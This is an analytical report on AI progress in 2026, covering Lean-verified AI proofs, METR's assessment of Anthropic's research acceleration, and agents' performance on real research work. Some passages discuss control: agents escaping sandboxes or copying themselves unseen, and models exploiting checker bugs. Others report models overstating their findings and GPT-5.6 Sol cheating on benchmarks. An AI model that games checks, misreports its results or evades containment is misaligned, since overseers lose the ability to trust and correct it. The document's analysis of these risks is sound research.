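Some of this progress may reflect how hard companies tried. In August, OpenAI reported that an unreleased Astra model had solved ten open problems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing models, Sol and Fable, then solved at least one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to solve, so the comparison somewhat understates Astra's advantage. Still, the existing models had an ability that nobody had noticed because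 nobody had asked the right question. A developer could overlook a dangerous ability in the same way.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares five models under the same limits. Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered important and difficult, and each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. In repeated attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, which suggests its lead was not luck. With larger budgets, it solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000.

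So Astra was a real advance, although in September it still failed at most problems of this kind. Its score also understates its mathematical ability, because the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Formalising a proof, or translating it into such a language, can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's result on distances took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

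### Why mathematics moved so fast

Machine checking lets developers train models cheaply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of basic word problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mint attributes much of the progress since then to mathematical answers being either right or wrong. Lean lets a program mark whole proofs as well as final answers.

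A large proof also divides into smaller statements that different agents can work on at the same time. The start-up Axiom Math used this to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages. Its agents found their own tasks and produced some 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Lean can confirm that the pieces fit together, so nobody has to coordinate every agent.

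AI research only partly meets these conditions. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or whether a training method lowers a model's loss, and a developer can reward agents for improving those numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should also work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI's ability to build AI.

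But experimental results are less conclusive than proofs. A training method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and a benchmark can have faults, as FrontierMath did. Nobody has a program that can check whether a research question is worth asking or whether a new safety test measures the right thing, and METR's staff had to judge the models' test designs themselves.

Time and computing power also limit AI research more than they limit mathematics. One program checked the Riemann proof in 28 minutes, but testing whether a change improves a frontier model can require a training run that lasts months. An agent working on a proof needs little beyond the computing power it runs on, while 10,000 agents running training experiments would compete for the same chips.

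The agents' speed in mathematics is therefore a poor direct estimate of how much they could accelerate AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves open whether the ability extends far beyond mathematics and coding. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in AI, and one of the October manuscripts gives a method for multiplying very large matrices in fewer steps. So far, though, nobody has found a case in which the method is faster in practice.

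### Trusting proofs that nobody has fully understood

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, before understanding all of it. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean both certified that the proof was correct.

Lean makes this possible because people have to trust only a small part of it. A large outer program translates what a person or a model writes into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step in that language. If the kernel works, people need to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

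Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean" about a week before Alpöge's announcement. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to the Riemann proof:

- Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which other people had written and which fits on one line.
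- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove exactly that statement? Comparator, a tool built to resist submissions that try to cheat, confirmed that it does.
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also worked on an inert copy of the files, so malicious code in the originals could not interfere. Human referees have struggled with much shorter work. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct.

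Each of Buzzard's questions guards against something that can go wrong. The logic of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was flawless, but mathematicians argued over whether it answered the original question. In July 2026 a programmer published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The programmer had produced it with AI assistance, and it had passed Lean's check by exploiting a bug in the kernel. According to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. A strong model under pressure to pass a check may look for such bugs, which is a good reason to use several checkers.

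The protection also covers only work that someone has formalised. Buzzard's Xena Project blog reported that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers had Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

### New rules for mathematicians

A computer check can establish that a theorem is true without anyone being able to explain why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it.

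According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rules, which the programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, an author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

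Hiring committees face the same difficulty, because a long list of theorems is now weaker evidence of a candidate's skill. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well candidates understand them. Both sets of rules direct human judgement to explanation and selection, and increasingly leave correctness to machines.

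### What a proof checker can do for control

The Riemann proof is direct evidence that people can check work far beyond their own ability. Its certification did not depend on Claude's honesty or Alpöge's understanding, and a more capable model would have to pass the same check. Better systems therefore need not make results harder to verify, provided that the developer can state exactly what a correct result is and the checker is sound.

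However, the kernel checks only the finished proof. It would have accepted the same 17 million lines even if the agents had broken out of their test environment or copied themselves to another company's computers while working on the proof. Supervision has to catch actions like these, which leave no trace in a valid proof.

Formal proofs could still strengthen some of a developer's defences. Microsoft researchers began Lean to prove software correct. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that such proofs used to cost ten times as much as writing the program. AI is making them much cheaper. Buzzard had planned to take five years to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and in 2026 AI did it in 11 days.

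A developer could use the same methods to prove that a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, never lets a program open files outside it. An agent could then escape only through something the proof left out, such as a hardware fault. The proof would help less with an agent that needs access to systems outside the sandbox to do its job. When such an agent changes its successor's training code, the developer has to judge whether the change serves the company's purposes, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

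## Anthropic's models from October 2025 to October 2026

Public records of capability growth leave out unreleased models and cannot show whether AI is speeding up AI research. There is evidence on both for Anthropic, which publishes its own capability scores and gave METR unusually wide access to its internal data in autumn 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

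### The jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On the company's graph of the AECI, its in-house version of the capabilities index, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier rate, an eight-point gain took about six months.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these scores with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap so little that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To check whether progress has accelerated, the company splits the record at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, this ratio depends heavily on which model is chosen.

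| Record divided at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are nearly identical because they come from nearly the same models. The later slopes differ because the lines cover different lengths of time. The line from Opus 4.5 includes the ordinary progress between November and February, while the line from Opus 4.6 covers only the two months of the jump and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. Over such a short period, a one-point difference in the gain changes the yearly rate by six points. The gain visible on the graph is eight points in 61 days, or 48 points a year, which is well below 67.4. The jump is clear, but the fourfold ratio is almost useless as a growth rate.

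Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which returned close to the earlier trend. In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Opus 4.6, which rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

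Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, far too soon to show whether Mythos Preview had sped up the company's research. Even if Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for some weeks before then, they had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 without it.

Size is one explanation for the jump. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus tier. A move to a larger size raises the score once, and later models then improve at the old rate from that higher starting point. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it belongs to the smaller tier and stayed on that tier's trend. One outside guess is that Mythos Preview's training run took about 10^27 operations, roughly what the industry's long-run growth in training compute would predict. Kaplan wrote in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models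 took fewer than 10^26, but as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Mythos could be an exception.

Anthropic credited the work of its human researchers but gave no details. It may also have trained its models with its internal benchmarks more in mind, which would raise the AECI faster than a public index. Several of these causes could have contributed.

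In April 2026 nobody could tell whether Anthropic's models had made a one-time jump or begun a lasting increase in their rate of improvement. Anthropic's best model was then at 161 points. It would reach about 176 by April 2027 at the old rate of 15.5 points a year, or about 190 at 28.8 points a year.

### Code output as evidence of a speedup

The faster growth was more likely to last if AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's code output is one sign that it was. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged (added to the company's shared collection of finished code) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies for research, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the note.

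Eight times the code is not eight times the research, because researchers also think, write, talk to each other and run experiments. Kwa assumes that they spent half their time on coding before AI, and that AI has sped up nothing else. The simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way in economics to combine two inputs:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this factor researcher uplift.

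The formula fixes how easily code can substitute for other work, so Kwa tried a more general one with an adjustable elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is low, more code is nearly worthless without more of everything else, but when it is high, researchers can do more of whichever takes fewer resources. The table gives three of the results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for eightfold code | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
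|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can substitute for other research work. When extra code is worth little without more of the other work, researchers move their time to that work, so the company's code output could rise eightfold only if AI made coding extremely fast. The time saved then helps the rest of the research. In the extreme case, where code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, so the eightfold figure rules that case out. When code substitutes easily for other work, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code.

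A weaker assumption is that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range, 1.83, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

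Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because of its timing. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and the newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5.

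This still overstates the effect on Anthropic's progress, which also depends on chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.5 would then make research about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55), and the Cobb-Douglas figure of 2.83 would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are a guess, and Kwa's other main input, that researchers spend half their time coding, is only the median of the values that people Kwa asked considered reasonable. Even so, the calculation makes it hard to believe that AI was having almost no effect by mid-2026.

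### What Anthropic's staff report

Employees' own estimates are much higher. Power users in an earlier Anthropic survey reported a median uplift of two and a mean above three, according to wunan, who suspected that both were inflated. In a March 2026 survey, the median was four. That survey was a voluntary Slack poll with 130 responses. Respondents chose from fixed options, and the question included an example uplift of 1.25, which may have influenced their answers.

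By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had estimated half that multiple for Claude Mythos 5.

METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People also misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.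 Many of those developers, unlike Anthropic's staff, were new to the tools.

Even an accurate survey of uplift would not settle how much AI speeds up research, because that also depends on the exponent used to convert uplift into research speed. With Greenblatt's exponent, a twelvefold uplift would make research almost four times as fast. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of its progress would take an uplift of about 40, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19. With that exponent, a twelvefold uplift would make research only 1.6 times as fast. The surveys are better evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last, which would be surprising if AI's contribution had stalled.

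### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* between 12 August and 29 October and published it on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might prevent further acceleration.

The published version lists its evidence, and thezvi quotes the list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers. It also gave METR historical data on its algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, as well as internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive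 ones. Two Anthropic employees who specialise in measuring the speedup met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

The internal models matter most for the growth rate. METR had scores for three of them, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

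METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company made as much progress in the year after October 2025 as in the two years before. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a small model, had put the factor at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

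Anthropic's internal models kept improving faster than the old rate after Mythos Preview, so a single jump in April no longer accounts for the record. thezvi notes that one could still argue from the released models alone that growth returned to the old rate after that jump. The internal models do not show how much of the jump came from Mythos Preview's size.

If the earlier slope was 15.5 points a year, as in Anthropic's fit up to Opus 4.5, 1.9 times that rate is about 29 points a year, and METR's interval corresponds to about 23 to 43 points a year. At the public index's original rate of five points per doubling of the time horizon, 29 points would be almost six doublings. The time horizon would then grow about 60-fold in a year, compared with about ninefold at the old rate. Nobody has shown that this conversion still holds for Anthropic's index and models this capable, so the 60-fold figure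 is a rough illustration of a doubled slope, not a measurement.

METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval covers the statistical uncertainty in the slopes, and this wider range also allows for doubts about what the index measures.

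Most of the METR team who worked on the project held this judgement, but not all. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reproduces in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an acceleration would ordinarily be surprising because research tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out, and progress depends on ever more compute. Faster growth would therefore require a remarkable increase in some other input.

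### How much of the rise came from AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious explanation other than AI, did not cause the acceleration. Compute still contributes to Anthropic's progress, but increasing it at a steady rate produces steady progress. If each tripling of compute adds the same number of points, a company that triples its compute every year gains the same amount every year. To gain twice as much, it would have to increase compute ninefold a year.

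METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae reports that METR estimates AI's share at about 80% but warns that the number is very uncertain. The share had grown since late 2025, when the acceleration began and other causes probably played a large part. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as mainly the work of people.

The 80% is AI's share of the rise in the growth rate, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the rise is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would be 1.9 − 0.72, or about 1.2. On these figures, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and a bit under two fifths of the current growth depends on it.

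The next table repeats the calculation for METR's wider range of growth rates and for a share of 50%, the lowest figure that could still count as about half. Each entry in the last two columns is the current rate divided by the rate without AI.

| Current rate (old rate = 1) | AI caused 50% of the rise | AI caused 80% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

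So METR's conclusions are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a doubling. The calculation somewhat understates AI's total effect because it assumes AI contributed nothing to the old rate, although Anthropic's researchers already used AI assistants before October 2025. The central value of 1.6 is close to the 1.7 that Kwa's best guess implies for the spring. Both numbers rest on guesses, but one starts from benchmark scores and the other from code.

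The way AI produces the speedup affects how much control developers keep. Interviewees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. People still choose most research directions, so recursive self-improvement has begun only partially. A person who directs an assistant usually sees at least some of what it does. Once an AI system picks the experiments and interprets the results, the developer learns about the research mostly from that system or from the software that monitors it.

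METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It is not very confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding from the public version. The finding gives some reason to expect next year's growth to be at least as fast, but a shortage that neither METR nor Anthropic has foreseen could still slow it.

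### Reasons for doubt

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could delete anything in it that was not already public. Anthropic deleted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the deleted material. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

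The missing pages might not settle the matter even if they were published. According to METR, much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to reconcile it all. thezvi suspects that METR published only the argument it was allowed to make, and that the deleted material contains a stronger one. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

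METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors but alarm regulators, so it was unclear which result would benefit the company.

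The AECI may overstate the capabilities of Anthropic's models because it favours tasks with checkable answers. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Gregory Lewis's objection to units also applies, since the factor of 1.9 compares points gained at different levels of the scale.

Revenue is a rough check that does not rely on benchmarks, and it does not clearly show an acceleration. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that increase in growth came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had. Revenue also depends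 on prices and the supply of chips, and it does not reflect models that are not for sale.

Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the factor of 1.9 because it is the ratio of the current rate to the earlier one. If the company's normal rate were 20% higher than its actual rate between 2023 and 2025, the current rate would be only about 1.6 times normal. A slow start would also help explain why the public index, which tracks the best model from any developer, shows no second acceleration as large as the one in 2024. A company that starts behind its rivals can speed up by catching up with them, without the best models improving any faster.

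METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Even if faster compute growth is ruled out, new ideas, better training data and a larger staff remain possible causes. METR had data on headcount and on who was responsible for which advances, so it did not simply credit AI with whatever compute could not explain. Readers also have to take its reasoning about these causes on trust.

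METR also lists reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates rose further shortly before the assessment ended, so an average over the whole year would understate the latest pace. If AI takes over more research tasks, progress could speed up again. The AECI has also at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which is the reverse of the worry about checkable tasks. METR does not say that the possible overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends further above its central estimate than below it.

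### What Anthropic and others had expected

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose through the year. In April, the Mythos Preview system card said the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace, and that AI helped mostly with engineering work and less with research judgement. In August, the company's risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but did not say it had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for the models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at a factor of at least 1.5.

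In a separate review published on the same day as its assessment, METR wrote that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had read both the public and private versions of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covered events up to 15 July. It therefore predates most of the internal models that raised METR's estimate, which explains part of the gap.

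Another part may come from definitions. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's factor of 1.9 compares this year's growth with earlier growth. In the worked example, growth is 1.9 times the old rate but only 1.6 times what it would be without AI. A company could therefore truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed even though its models' capabilities were growing almost twice as fast as before. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed.

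Outsiders had expected a smaller speedup. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial speedup, according to thezvi. These predictions were reasonable when they were made. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, estimated that the research engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from about 1.4 at the start of the year to 1.6 at the time of writing. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, these imply overall speedups of about 1.2 and 1.3. An estimate based on that spring's tools would have been out of date by autumn, after Anthropic had trained several more models.

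Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and confirmed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. McCandlish also highlighted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, and its view that development could by default accelerate further.

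McCandlish acknowledged that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them. McCandlish argued that the details are commercially valuable, and that an exact account of what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for specific training methods, but less convincing for figures such as the share of progress due to AI, which would do little to help a rival copy that progress. McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised that the company would release a report in the following weeks with its own analysis of its pace.

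## How AI agents do on real research work

METR found Anthropic's acceleration using an index made up mostly of tasks with checkable answers. Agents do much worse on the work that researchers at OpenAI and Google give them, and they failed when evaluators asked them to do whole research projects. Benchmarks therefore overstate what agents can do in AI research today. It is harder to tell whether they also overstate a year's growth, which depends on whether the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work is widening.

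### What the companies recorded

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose, but the agents often had human help. Over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably have taken a person four to eight hours.

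A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, estimates how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rate varies a great deal with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 72% for answering technical questions and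 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Agents seem to struggle even with some work whose results are easy to check. It is easy to tell whether the code that runs finished models works, yet agents did worse at writing it than at almost anything else. The size of the existing codebase may matter as much as how easily the results can be checked.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show change over time. Google does not consider the model close to an automated researcher. According to FutureSearch, the model card lists Google's thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached.

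### A gap of more than thirtyfold

Naam used these charts to work out the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faults in the agents' tools.

For comparison, Naam converted the models' capability scores into benchmark time horizons, counting every five index points as one doubling. The benchmark horizon was roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's forecast of very rapid progress, gave a time horizon that was too long by a factor of more than 100.

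Part of the gap comes from whose time the two measures count. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates reflect people who know its systems, a task it counts as 16 minutes could take more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. The gap at OpenAI would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam accepts this difference but points out that a factor of ten is not enough to explain the gap.

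The rest probably comes from what counts as success. METR suspected this more than a year earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI slowed developers down in METR's early-2025 experiment, where many of the tasks were about that long. METR's *Research Update* (2025) proposed that models do better on tasks that a program can score, partly because AI developers train them on such tasks. METR's *Notes* summarises a later result that supports this. METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to judge AI agents' code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half.

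### Whether the gap is widening

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days, real research work would trail the benchmark trend by about 22 months if the gap stayed constant.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening. Between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would have nearly doubled if it had followed the benchmark trend, but it grew far more slowly. If that continued, benchmarks would overstate how much agents improve each year, as well as how capable they are now.

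A rough calculation from the two published bands shows that how strongly OpenAI's data support this depends on the choice of 80%. The calculation uses the geometric midpoints of the bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as typical task lengths and fits METR's S-shaped curve to each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
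| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.2-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6-fold |

The length of real tasks that agents complete 50% of the time grew about as fast as it has on METR's benchmark, where the estimates since 2023 are 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. The length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew, because success now depends less on task length. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, while in October it reduced them by only 37%. Success now falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it also rises more slowly as they get shorter, so agents still reach 80% only on tasks of a few minutes.

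The 80% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only eight minutes. Naam's estimate doesn't depend on this extrapolation because it uses OpenAI's monthly success rates by task length. But the calculation makes it doubtful that performance on real work is falling behind at every level of reliability.

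Changes in what researchers delegate could distort both horizons. If researchers learned which hard tasks agents fail and stopped assigning them, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved. Researchers could also respond to a better model by giving it vaguer, more ambitious work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that, for this reason, OpenAI's figures do not isolate changes in capability.

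OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. They were also delegating more work overall. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 in May. With so much new work in the sample, the March and October figures probably cover rather different tasks.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI avoided this problem by setting its own task. Its evaluation, InnovationEval, tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth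 of computing. Epoch AI then compared the improvement from the agent's method with that from the human one.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Managers who relied on such reports could devote computing power to methods that barely work, and might wrongly conclude that automated research was going well.

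GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a related fault on METR's benchmark, where it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of its estimates robust. Even the lowest would be longer than a full working day, so a long benchmark horizon did not mean the model could invent a good training method.

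Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are a poor measure of their ability to invent. They still did not fully match the method's performance, which suggests that getting an idea to work was an obstacle as well as thinking of it.

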